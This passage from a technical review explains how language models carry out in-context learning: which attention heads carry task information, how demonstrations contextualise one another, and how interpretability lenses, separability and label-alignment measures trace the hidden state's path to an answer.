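They conclude that in-context learning takes two steps. In the first, which they call contextualisation, each demonstration takes in information from earlier ones. This happens in the lower half of the layers. Heads mostly in the middle and upper layers then move information from the demonstrations to the last token. Most of the top ten function-vector heads for each task took part in this second step.

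How much contextualisation matters also depends on the model. In Gemma-2 27B, the parallel circuit reached 80% on capitals, close to the full model's 89%, but only 34% on capitalisation, where the full model made no errors.

Bakalova and colleagues then replaced the information on each connection more selectively. When the last token read its keys and values from other correct pairs of countries and capitals, the model stayed accurate. When it read them from mismatched pairs such as France and London, the model failed. The same happened on three of the other tasks, so these connections carry the relation between input and output. The exception was the athletes and sports task, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy with mismatched pairs, as long as each pair still consisted of an athlete and a sport.

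The connections between demonstrations mostly carry information about the type of the inputs or outputs. On the capitals task, replacing earlier countries with other countries did not lower accuracy, but replacing them with random words did.

Bakalova and colleagues also tested whether the last token favours demonstrations that resemble the test input. In one test, they replaced the keys it reads from the demonstrations' outputs with keys from other correct prompts for the same task. In another, they replaced the last token's queries in the same way. On the capitals task with ten demonstrations, accuracy was 81% after either replacement, compared with 80% before. Accuracy did not clearly change on any of the five tasks.

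This is evidence against similarity matching on these tasks, but classification may still use it. The label for a new review can be copied from a similar review. The capital of a new country, however, usually appears nowhere in the prompt, so any correct country-capital pair shows the task about as well as any other. Bakalova and colleagues object that the evidence for similarity matching in Cho and colleagues' circuit comes mainly from comparing hidden states, not from intervening on them.

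### When the examples are ambiguous

Demonstrations are no longer interchangeable when some of them fit more than one task. The past tense of "put" is "put", so a demonstration with this verb could also be an example of copying. Bakalova and colleagues built prompts with seven such ambiguous demonstrations and three unambiguous ones. On these prompts, the full model was 95% accurate and the parallel circuit was 56% accurate. Connecting neighbouring demonstrations raised the circuit's accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of connections, some passing through the separators, raised it to 90%.

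Bakalova and colleagues considered two ways in which contextualisation might help. Ambiguous demonstrations might receive information from the others that the task is the past tense, or unambiguous demonstrations might change in response to the ambiguous ones so that they can outweigh them. To test this, they replaced the keys and values that the last token reads from one kind of demonstration with those from prompts in which all the demonstrations were of a single kind. Accuracy before any replacement was 90%.

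| Demonstrations with replaced keys and values | Taken from all-ambiguous prompts | Taken from all-unambiguous prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The seven ambiguous ones | 90% | 94% |
| The three unambiguous ones | 2% | 46% |

The 46% is the most informative result. The replacements still came from unambiguous examples of the past tense, but the model had processed those examples without any ambiguous ones nearby. Accuracy fell by almost half, so the last token needs more information from an unambiguous example than the word pair alone. This supports the second explanation, that the model's answer depends on how earlier heads changed the hidden states of the unambiguous examples in response to the ambiguous ones.

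### A separate vector for each example

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how the demonstrations' contributions combine in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, using five ordinary and five ambiguous tasks. It computed a function vector for each prompt by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads at the last token, whereas earlier work averaged function vectors over many prompts.

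To extract a vector $v_i$ for demonstration $i$, they masked attention so that the last token could attend only to that demonstration and the test input. They then summed the outputs of the same heads again. If $v^{(b)}$ is the full function vector of prompt $b$, they looked for weights $w_i$ such that

$$v^{(b)} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i^{(b)}$$

They chose the weights by least squares, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

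$$\min_{w}\; \sum_b \Big\| v^{(b)} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i^{(b)} \Big\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Each position in the prompt has one weight, which must work for all prompts in the batch.

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, but this doesn't guarantee a good fit, because the mask also changes the weights. Softmax redistributes the attention from the masked tokens to the remaining ones, and the altered hidden state at the last token changes the queries of later heads.

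In Gemma-2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual function vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean $R^2$, the share of variation the fit explains, was at least 0.875. When Wang and colleagues used demonstration vectors from the wrong prompts, the cosine was still often 0.80–0.85 and $R^2$ 0.70–0.80. Much of the fit therefore comes from what a task's demonstrations have in common, and a smaller part from the particular demonstrations in a prompt. The fit collapsed when they shuffled the entries of the demonstration vectors and randomly flipped the entries' signs.

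They also injected the fitted and actual vectors into zero-shot prompts, choosing the layer and scale that gave the highest accuracy. With three or five demonstrations, the fitted vectors recovered most of the actual vectors' accuracy. In a smaller test with 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two models, the fitted vectors reached 82% to 112% of the actual vectors' accuracy.

But this sum doesn't show what each demonstration would contribute on its own. The mask restricts only what the last token can attend to, so the hidden states of demonstration $i$ still include information from earlier demonstrations. Wang and colleagues therefore blocked attention between the demonstrations, and between them and the test input, and repeated the analysis. They call this the uncontextualised model.

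The sum was still a good approximation, but the weights changed. The next table shows the weights for past-tense prompts with five demonstrations, of which only the second and fourth were unambiguous.

| Model | First | Second (unambiguous) | Third | Fourth (unambiguous) | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontextualised | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Contextualised | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

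Without contextualisation, the last demonstration has the largest weight even though it is ambiguous. With contextualisation, its weight is close to zero, and the two unambiguous demonstrations carry most of the weight.

Attention weights changed in a similar way. On past-tense prompts with ten demonstrations, three of them unambiguous, contextualisation raised those three demonstrations' share of the function-vector heads' attention from 32% to 61%. An even split would have been 30%. On ordinary tasks with ten demonstrations, these heads favoured the most recent demonstrations without contextualisation, and contextualisation spread their attention more evenly.

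### What the keys and queries contribute

Wang and colleagues replaced keys and queries separately to find out why unambiguous demonstrations get more attention. On several ambiguous tasks, the heads somewhat favoured these demonstrations even in the uncontextualised model. This preference disappeared when the ambiguous demonstrations received keys from unambiguous ones in other prompts, so at least part of it is in the keys before the demonstrations exchange any information.

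The last token's query depends on both the demonstrations and the test input. When Wang and colleagues replaced this query with one from a prompt with unrelated demonstrations, attention moved from unambiguous to ambiguous demonstrations. When they used one from a prompt with a different test input, the heads mainly attended less to the demonstrations overall. So in most of the ambiguous tasks, the demonstrations largely determine which of them the heads use. The main exception was capitalisation, where changing the test input had the larger effect on which demonstrations the heads attended to most.

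This is compatible with Bakalova and colleagues' finding that replacing keys or queries makes almost no difference on ordinary tasks. They took the replacements from correct prompts for the same task, where every demonstration identifies the task about equally well, so moving attention from one demonstration to another changes little. On ambiguous prompts, moving attention can replace evidence for the past tense with evidence for copying.

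### Separating attention from content

Contextualisation can improve a function vector by changing where heads attend or what they copy. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by running both the contextualised and uncontextualised models. They then computed the last token's attention using queries and keys from one run and values from either the same run or the other.

Let $F(a, b)$ be the highest accuracy that the resulting function vector achieves when injected into zero-shot prompts. The first argument is 1 if the queries and keys are contextualised and 0 if they aren't, and the second does the same for the values. The total gain from contextualisation is

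$$G = F(1,1) - F(0,0)$$

They divided this gain with the Shapley value, averaging over the two possible orders:

$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(0,1)\big]$$

$$\phi_{V} = \tfrac12\big[F(0,1) - F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1) - F(1,0)\big]$$

Wang and colleagues write that the two shares sum to $G$ when the effects are additive. In fact they always do, because $F(1,0)$ and $F(0,1)$ cancel when the two formulas are added. The sum therefore can't show whether the two changes work independently. That depends on the interaction:

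$$I = F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0)$$

The interaction is zero if each change adds the same amount with or without the other, and positive if they help more together than separately. The query-key share can also be written as $F(1,0) - F(0,0) + I/2$, and the value share as $F(0,1) - F(0,0) + I/2$, so each includes half of the interaction. Two invented cases show what this can hide:

| | Case A | Case B |
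|---|---|---|
| Neither contextualised, $F(0,0)$ | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Only queries and keys, $F(1,0)$ | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Only values, $F(0,1)$ | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Both, $F(1,1)$ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Query-key share, $\phi_{QK}$ | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Value share, $\phi_V$ | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Interaction, $I$ | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The shares are the same in both cases. In case A, contextualising the values adds 0.15 whether or not the queries and keys are contextualised. In case B, it adds 0.05 without contextualised queries and keys and 0.25 with them, because better values help more when the heads attend to the right demonstrations.

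Wang and colleagues counted a share as active if it was at least 0.05. They applied this threshold to every combination of model, task, number of demonstrations and, for ambiguous tasks, demonstration order.

| Active share | Ambiguous tasks (180 combinations) | Ordinary tasks (90 combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys only | 93 | 25 |
| Values only | 3 | 5 |
| Both | 53 | 12 |
| Neither | 31 | 48 |

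On ambiguous tasks, the query-key share was active in 146 combinations and the value share in 56. So contextualisation improves function vectors more consistently by changing where heads attend than by changing what they copy. Changing the values helped in some cases and hurt in others.

In the 53 combinations with two active shares, an interaction of 0.10 would be enough to make both shares active even if neither change helped on its own. We can't tell from the counts how often this happened, but Wang and colleagues also plot all four accuracies for each combination, so we can calculate the interaction from those. They measure the accuracy of an injected vector, though, so the shares may differ for a model's answers to ordinary prompts.

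### Tracing an added number

In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) traced how information about an addition task gets from the demonstrations to the last token. They gave Llama-3-8B-instruct prompts with five demonstrations, such as "5→8" and "20→23", followed by a test input. In each prompt, the model had to add the same number $k$, here 3, to every input. It could infer $k$ only from the demonstrations. The model answered correctly 87% of the time.

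To find the heads that carry $k$ to the last token, Hu and colleagues gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient $c_h$ between 0 and 1. They multiplied each head's average output for a given $k$ by its coefficient, and injected the sum into zero-shot prompts. They then adjusted the coefficients to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(x + k)\big] + \lambda \sum_h c_h$$

where $x$ is the test input. The second term pushes the coefficients of unhelpful heads towards zero. Only 33 heads kept a coefficient above 0.2, and the plain sum of their outputs gave an accuracy of 85%. The 33 heads with the highest function-vector scores reached only 31%. That score tests heads one at a time, whereas this method looks for heads that work well together.

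Most of the 33 heads didn't need to carry information about $k$. Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 30 of them with their averages over all values of $k$, and accuracy was still 79%. These 30 heads may help with other things, such as making the model answer with a number. In ordinary prompts with five demonstrations, averaging the outputs of the remaining three heads lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%, while averaging three of the 30 instead rarely had a noticeable effect. The three heads therefore bring most of the information about $k$ to the last token, but the model can still get many answers right without their information.

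Each of these heads represents $k$ in only a few dimensions. Hu and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to each head's average outputs for the 30 values of $k$. Six directions explained 97% of the variation. Keeping only those six lowered the accuracy of the injected vector from 79% to 76%.

Within these six dimensions, Hu and colleagues found directions along which the head's output rises and falls regularly as $k$ increases. Four have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 10 and encode the units digit, so the output along them is nearly the same for $k = 7$ and $k = 17$. The other two have periods of 25 and 50 and distinguish small numbers from large ones. When they kept only the first four directions of the strongest head, the model usually got the units digit right even when the whole answer was wrong.

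They then traced the contents of these dimensions back to the demonstrations. If $P$ is the projection onto a head's six dimensions, its output $a_n$ at the last token $n$ splits into one term for each token $s$ that it attends to:

$$P a_n = \sum_{s \le n} \alpha_{n,s}\, P\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

As before, $\alpha_{n,s}$ is the attention weight and $x_s$ is the normalised hidden state that enters the head's layer. The largest terms came from the output tokens of the demonstrations, such as "8" in "5→8". In a prompt whose demonstrations added different numbers, Hu and colleagues found that the term from each output token was most similar to the head's average output for the number added in that demonstration.

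The terms from different demonstrations also tend to balance one another. When the signal for $k$ was stronger than usual at one output token, it was often weaker at others. For the strongest head, across the ten pairs of output tokens, the negative correlations summed to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27. If the five signals were independent and each had a variance of 1, their sum would have a variance of 5, but these correlations reduce it to about 1.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that later demonstrations correct errors from earlier ones. The correlations fit this explanation, but they didn't change the signal at one token to see whether the signal at later tokens changed.

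Results were similar in two smaller Llama models but weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B, where injecting the outputs of the best three heads gave an accuracy of 29%, compared with 91% for ordinary prompts. This may be partly because Qwen splits numbers into separate digits.

The traced terms also imply that the subtraction happens before these three heads act. The token "8" has the same embedding in "5→8", where the added number is 3, as in "2→8", where it is 6. Earlier heads must therefore have moved the input to the position of the "8", and heads or MLPs must have computed the difference there, before the three heads in layers 13 and 15 copied it. Hu and colleagues didn't identify these earlier components.

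Every term of the formula depends on earlier heads through key and value composition. A head's output at the last token can therefore change if earlier heads change the hidden states of the demonstrations, even when the head's own matrices and the last token's query stay the same.

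## How do successive layers turn the hidden state into an answer?

In classification tasks, a model's layers turn the hidden state into an answer in two stages. The earlier layers separate the hidden states of test inputs with different labels. The later layers align that separation with the labels' unembedding vectors, so that the model can output the right label. Demonstrations help mainly with the second stage. To establish this, researchers had to read hidden states long before the last layer, and every method of reading them introduces some distortion.

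### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's last normalisation and its unembedding vectors to a hidden state from a middle layer $l$:

$$z_v^{(l)} = u_v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\big(h_n^{(l)}\big)$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). At the last layer, it gives the model's own logits. At an earlier layer, it gives the logits the model would produce if all later layers added nothing.

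In GPT-2, predictions from the early layers were often nonsense. Later layers predicted words of roughly the right kind, and the predictions then improved gradually. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive". Another text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. Although the model could have copied the second "plasma" from the first phrase, the word became the top token only in the very last layers.

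The lens works only if the middle layers represent tokens along roughly the same directions as the last layer does. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate the hidden state at every layer and still compute the same answer, in which case the lens would show nonsense. Residual connections and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, probably discourage this, but they don't rule it out.

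Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens works badly on several models. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top token in more than half the layers is often just the input token, which would be a colon on the sentiment prompt. The lens also systematically favours some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model.

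Belrose and colleagues give three reasons. The lens leaves out the vector that later layers add, which may be far from zero on average. A few entries of the hidden state can have very high variance in some layers but not others. The directions in which hidden states vary also change gradually from layer to layer.

### Learned corrections

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for this with a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

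$$z_v^{(l)} = u_v \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\big(A_l h_n^{(l)} + b_l\big)$$

They trained both to bring the lens's prediction close to the model's final prediction. This greatly reduced the bias and made the lens's predictions more accurate. However, the training rewards guessing the final answer even if the model hasn't reached it by layer $l$. On prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the final answer, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

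That criticism comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, here describing how a small change at layer $l$ would change the final hidden states. As *U-Space* (2026) explains, the logit lens treats the remaining layers as if they left the hidden state unchanged, while the Jacobian lens replaces them with an average Jacobian. That matrix is the same for every prompt, although the true derivatives differ.

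The average includes effects on both the current token and later ones, so Anthropic describes the lens as finding activity that makes a word more likely at some point in the future. The lens is useful for finding intermediate steps, but the logit lens more directly shows when a label becomes the next token.

A lens can also miss information that the model can use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports that in a Llama model, a function vector produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens detected it in only 5.6% of cases. A tuned lens didn't improve on that figure, and it failed to close 13 of 14 such gaps across the models and tasks. But this version could only rescale and shift each entry of the hidden state, so it could not have undone a rotation.

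### Separability and label alignment

Yang and colleagues, who object to studying heads and hidden states as separate entities, use two geometric properties to explain when a model classifies correctly. Take $n$ test inputs, each with the label A or B, and let $h_i$ be the normalised hidden state at the last token of the $i$-th prompt. For any direction $w$ of length one, the separability along $w$ is the share of hidden states that fall on the correct side of a boundary at right angles to $w$:

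$$S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\#\{i \in A : w \cdot h_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i \in B : w \cdot h_i < 0\}\Big)$$

The maximum separability $S^*$ is the highest value of $S(w)$ over all directions. Yang and colleagues prove that the model's accuracy can't exceed it:

$$\text{accuracy} \le S^*$$

If A and B were the only tokens, the model would choose A whenever $(u_A - u_B) \cdot h_i \ge 0$. This is a linear boundary, so the model's accuracy would equal the separability along $u_A - u_B$, which cannot exceed the separability along the best direction. Adding the rest of the vocabulary can only lower the accuracy, because the model could then wrongly choose a token other than A or B.

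Accuracy reaches the bound under two conditions:

1. For every test input, A or B has a higher logit than any other token.
2. The difference $u_A - u_B$ points in the direction of maximum separability.

Label alignment measures the second condition. Exact agreement isn't necessary, because with a finite number of hidden states, a range of directions gives the same $S^*$. With more than two labels, a similar bound applies to each pair. If the labels are equally common, accuracy can't exceed the average of the pairwise separabilities.

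### An example in two dimensions

Suppose hidden states have two entries, and the unembedding vectors are (0, 1) for "positive" and (0, −1) for "negative". Two positive reviews have hidden states (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and two negative reviews have hidden states (−3, 0.5) and (−3, −0.5).

The first entry splits the reviews perfectly by sentiment, so a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states, could score 100%. The model's choice between the two labels depends only on the second entry, which is unrelated to sentiment, so the model is right half the time.

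Rotating all four hidden states anticlockwise leaves the probe's score at 100%, because a rotation keeps the clusters apart, but it changes the model's accuracy. The table also shows what happens if the vocabulary includes a third token, "good", with the unembedding vector (2, 0).

| Rotation | Probe | Model with two tokens | Model with "good" added | Share of variance along label difference | Gap between clusters, in standard deviations |
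|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0 |
| 10° | 100% | 100% | 50% | 6% | 2.1 |
| 30° | 100% | 100% | 50% | 26% | 6.9 |
| 60° | 100% | 100% | 75% | 74% | 20.8 |
| 90° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | Unlimited |

With only two tokens in the vocabulary, a rotation of 10° is enough for full accuracy, even though the clusters still differ mostly along the first axis. When the vocabulary also includes "good", full accuracy requires a much larger rotation, because at small angles the positive reviews still point towards "good". So the first condition can fail long after the model has the two labels in the right order.

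### How the two properties change across layers

The maximum separability is too hard to compute directly, so Yang and colleagues trained a logistic classifier on half of the hidden states and used its accuracy on the other half. For label alignment they used several measures, including the two in the last columns of the table. A further one is the cosine similarity between the label difference and the directions in which the hidden states vary most. They also measured the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions with substantial variance:

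$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is proportional to the variance along the $i$-th main direction. If ten directions had equal variance and the rest had none, the effective dimension would be 10.

The experiments covered seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Three of the six datasets involve classifying a text by sentiment, subjectivity or question type, and the other three involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had eight randomly chosen demonstrations.

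In the early layers, separability rose quickly and the effective dimension increased, while label alignment stayed low. Separability then levelled off, the effective dimension fell, and all the measures of label alignment rose together. Without demonstrations, label alignment rose much less and the effective dimension kept increasing.

The layer at which the second stage began varied by task. In the 80-layer Llama 2 70B, Yang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the directions in which the hidden states varied most. For film reviews, the resulting tokens were irrelevant at layer 20 but included "negative" at layer 21. On the subjectivity dataset, the label "objective" didn't appear until layer 52.

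In *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval*, Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on three datasets, one of them new. Separability again peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment rose only in the final ones. They used a simpler measure of alignment, the cosine similarity between a hidden state and the correct label's unembedding vector, so the order of the stages doesn't depend on one set of measures.

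### What demonstrations improve

Demonstrations raised the accuracy of Llama 2 70B by about 80 percentage points over zero-shot prompts but raised separability only slightly. Even without demonstrations, the hidden states of positive and negative reviews are easy to tell apart. Yang and colleagues conclude that low label alignment is the main obstacle in the zero-shot case.

The size of the gain needs some care. An answer counted as correct only if the right label beat every other token in the vocabulary, and zero-shot accuracy was 0.24%. A model that merely confused the two labels would be right about half the time, so the zero-shot model must mostly have predicted tokens that weren't labels at all. Much of the 80-point gain could therefore come from meeting the first condition, as when "good" stops winning in the example. (*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*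 (2025) attributes the two conditions to different heads, some of which keep hidden states near the set of labels while others turn them towards the right one.)

Changing the demonstrations had similar effects. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24, separability barely changed, but label alignment and accuracy improved. Both also improved when they chose demonstrations whose hidden states were closest to that of the test input.

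They then replaced the labels with symbols such as "@" and "#". Accuracy fell, and the rise in label alignment was smaller and came later. On SNLI, a dataset with the labels "true", "maybe" and "false", the word "False" appeared among the main directions at layer 24, although the prompt no longer used it as a label. The symbols appeared only at layer 45, and both kinds of token were still present in the last layers. The model seems to represent the meaning of the answer first and convert it into a symbol later. Some of the errors may occur because the original words still compete with the symbols.

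### Filtering out other directions

In the second stage, the layers must also stretch some directions or shrink others, because the effective dimension of the hidden states falls and rotation alone would leave it unchanged. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) found something similar when it compared hidden states under different instructions. Shifts and rotations brought the model's behaviour closer to that under the new instruction, but only affine maps, which can also stretch and mix directions, nearly reproduced the arrangement of the hidden states.

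To see which directions each layer keeps, Yang and colleagues measured how much of each main direction at one layer lies in the space spanned by the main directions at the next. Most layers after the start of the second stage kept directions corresponding to label words and related terms, and dropped those corresponding to unrelated tokens. In the final layers this pattern reversed, and the logit lens became slightly less accurate.

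If irrelevant directions get in the way of the answer, removing them early should help. Yang and colleagues kept only the ten main directions of variation at a layer and applied the unembedding to the result:

$$\tilde h_i = \bar h + V_{10} V_{10}^\top (h_i - \bar h)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state and the columns of $V_{10}$ are the ten directions. This raised the accuracy of the logit lens by more than 10 percentage points in some layers, especially those just after the start of the second stage. The gains were smaller on the datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. A single direction was sometimes enough on tasks with two labels, but keeping only one or two lowered accuracy at every layer on a dataset with six question types.

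The result shows that information about the label lies in a few prominent directions by that point. It is weaker evidence that the later layers work by filtering. Yang and colleagues found the ten directions by comparing hidden states from many prompts, which a model can't do while processing a single prompt. They also skipped the remaining layers, so the test doesn't show whether filtering would have helped those layers.

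### Which heads affect which property?

To connect the two stages to attention heads, Yang and colleagues ranked previous-token heads by how much attention each token gives to the one before it, and induction heads by how much attention the last colon gives to the labels in the demonstrations. They then zeroed the outputs of the top 10% of heads in each ranking (512 heads in Llama 2 70B). As a control, they zeroed the outputs of the same number of random heads. The table gives the average accuracy over the six datasets.

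| Model | Intact | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 80.57% | 33.11% | 2.50% | 79.13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.09% | 26.89% | 0.92% | 77.89% |
| Llama 2 13B | 74.79% | 23.19% | 1.16% | 73.49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.20% | 31.49% | 0.00% | 47.86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.13% | 10.59% | 0.70% | 48.15% |
| Gemma 7B | 79.06% | 25.60% | 5.66% | 40.82% |
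| Gemma 2B | 66.16% | 16.24% | 1.20% | 36.48% |

Removing previous-token heads substantially lowered separability and narrowed the gap between the label clusters along the label difference, but had little effect on the other measures of label alignment. Removing induction heads left separability largely intact but sharply lowered every measure of label alignment. Without induction heads, Llama 2 70B still had most of the information needed to tell the labels apart, but its accuracy was only 2.50%, almost as low as with no demonstrations.

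This is the best evidence that the two stages depend on different heads, because measuring accuracy alone would have shown only that both kinds of heads matter. On zero-shot prompts, removing induction heads changed almost nothing, since there were no labels to attend to. Removing previous-token heads still lowered separability, so these heads also help process the test input itself.

The figures for the two largest models and Llama 2 13B are the most convincing. In the remaining four models, removing random heads caused drops of 27 to 38 percentage points, so part of the damage from the other removals probably comes from setting so many outputs to zero.

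The result is also consistent with Yin and Steinhardt, who found that removing induction heads from larger models had little effect when they left the strongest function-vector heads in place. Yang and colleagues selected heads that attend to demonstration labels without excluding any function-vector heads, so their 10% may include many of them.

In another test, models had to name a famous person's profession when none of the demonstrations included the right answer. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 57.78% to 37.78% without induction heads and to 1.11% without previous-token heads. Yang and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that induction heads work best when they can copy the right label. But the reversal didn't appear in Llama 3 8B, where accuracy fell from 68.89% to 6.67% without induction heads and to 15.56% without previous-token heads.

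### What a high probe score leaves open

The accuracy bound is not very informative for a small set of test inputs. If there are no more hidden states than entries in each one, and no hidden state is a linear combination of the others, then some boundary through the origin sorts them perfectly, even if the labels are random. Yang and colleagues used at most 1,000 test inputs per dataset, and the hidden states of all seven models have more than 2,000 entries. $S^*$ is therefore almost certainly 100% at most layers, so the bound doesn't restrict accuracy there.

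Testing the classifier on held-out hidden states avoids this problem, because a boundary that fits random labels won't work on new reviews. The theorem also holds if we define separability over all possible test inputs, and the classifier's held-out score estimates that separability. The estimate may be too low, because a few hundred examples may not be enough for the classifier to find the best boundary.

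A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In the two-dimensional example before rotation, the first entry predicts the sentiment perfectly but has no influence on the choice between the two labels. Barez and colleagues make the same point about the tuned lens. To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the hidden state along it and see whether the answer changes. Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens and found that the directions it relied on most also tended to affect the model's output strongly. Removing 512 heads is a less precise test because it changes much more than one direction.

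Both properties assume a fixed set of one-token labels. If the task is to name capitals, almost every test input has a different answer, so there are no label clusters to separate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their account may not extend to free text or multi-token answers.

### Clusters of tasks

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, studied tasks of this more open kind, such as naming the next letter or the last item of a list. They grouped hidden states by task instead of by label. For each layer, they compared the variance within each task to the squared distance between the tasks' average hidden states $\bar h_t$:

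$$\mathrm{TDNV} = \sum_{t \neq t'} \frac{\mathrm{var}_t + \mathrm{var}_{t'}}{2\,\|\bar h_t - \bar h_{t'}\|^2}$$

Jiang and colleagues call this ratio the task-distance normalised variance. It is low when prompts for the same task have similar hidden states and prompts for different tasks have hidden states that are far apart. Across the layers, the ratio first fell and then rose, and they call these two phases compression and expansion.

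Task vectors worked best when taken from the layer with the lowest ratio. After that layer, they became less effective and the logit lens became more accurate. Jiang and colleagues infer that early layers condense the demonstrations into a representation of the task, and later layers apply it to the test input. Hendel and colleagues proposed two similar stages, but Jiang and colleagues use ordinary runs to locate the change between them.

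More demonstrations lowered the ratio at all layers. At the most compressed layer, the variance within a task was roughly proportional to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of demonstrations, and the average hidden state approached a limit at about the same rate. Wrong demonstrations raised the ratio, but accuracy barely fell until more than 40% of the demonstrations were wrong.

Compression by task and separability by label are different properties. All sentiment prompts could lie close together and far from all translation prompts while the positive and negative reviews remain completely mixed. But a single layer can both move tasks apart and separate the labels within each task. Both studies found that the logit lens becomes accurate only after a change in the middle of the network.

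Jiang and colleagues found the same fall and rise in Mamba, a model that has no attention heads. A layer-by-layer pattern in the hidden states therefore can't show on its own that attention heads produce it. To show that, researchers need to intervene on the heads, as Yang and colleagues did when they removed heads.

### Good separation with poor accuracy

If label alignment is the main obstacle, two sets of demonstrations could separate the labels equally well and still lead to very different accuracies. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) found this in Llama 3.1 8B in *The Geometry of Prompting*. With five demonstrations, the model's accuracy at sorting sentences into five emotions ranged from below 10% to about 60%, depending on which demonstrations it saw. The separability of the final hidden states hardly changed, and separability varied across the layers in nearly the same way in the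 best and worst runs.

They measured separability by manifold capacity, which is the number of categories divided by the number of dimensions needed to keep them apart. To find the number of dimensions, they projected the hidden states onto random directions and counted how many were needed for a linear boundary to usually separate one category from the rest. If five categories need ten dimensions, the capacity is 0.5, and if they need only five, it is 1.

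Kirsanov and colleagues also swapped the labels consistently, so that "Joy" stood for anger, for example. The model failed to learn the new labels, but the capacity was about the same as with the correct ones. The hidden states still distinguished the emotions but were poorly aligned with the labels' unembedding vectors. With arbitrary letters as labels, the capacity was much lower, so poor alignment doesn't explain every failure.

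An instruction that listed the five emotions gave better accuracy than up to five demonstrations did, even though the demonstrations produced higher capacity. Part of the increase in capacity began before the last token. In the early and middle layers, demonstrations made the hidden states of the test sentence more separable by emotion. It made little difference whether the demonstrations' labels were correct, swapped or arbitrary, so this effect seems to come from the example sentences rather than their labels.

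Kirsanov and colleagues found that demonstrations clearly affected separability, while Yang and colleagues found only a small effect. Much of this difference may come from how they measured separability. Once a classifier sorts nearly all hidden states correctly, its score can't rise much further, but capacity can still increase if the same categories can be separated in fewer dimensions. Both groups found that differences in accuracy between sets of demonstrations came mainly from label alignment.

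## What does each kind of head do to the hidden state?

In classification tasks, some attention heads move the hidden state at the last token towards all the possible labels, while others move it towards the right label and away from the wrong ones. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2026) links the first effect to task recognition (identifying the set of possible labels) and the second to task learning (identifying which input takes which label). Removing each kind of head makes the model fail in a different way, which helps explain why studies disagree about how much induction heads matter.

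### Where the two terms come from

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated the two abilities by changing the labels in the prompt. They compared three versions of each task:

- With correct labels, a model can use both abilities.
- With random labels, each demonstration gets a label drawn by chance from the usual set. The prompt still shows that the answers are "positive" and "negative", but the pairs contain no information.
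- With abstract labels, numbers, letters or symbols replace the words, and the template gives no hint of the task. The pairs are consistent, so a model can learn the labels only from them.

The experiments covered 16 classification datasets and GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models. Accuracy with random labels was better than guessing even in models with 350 million parameters, but it stayed roughly flat as model size or the number of demonstrations increased. Accuracy with abstract labels rose with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with abstract labels as with the correct words.

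These abilities may also interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

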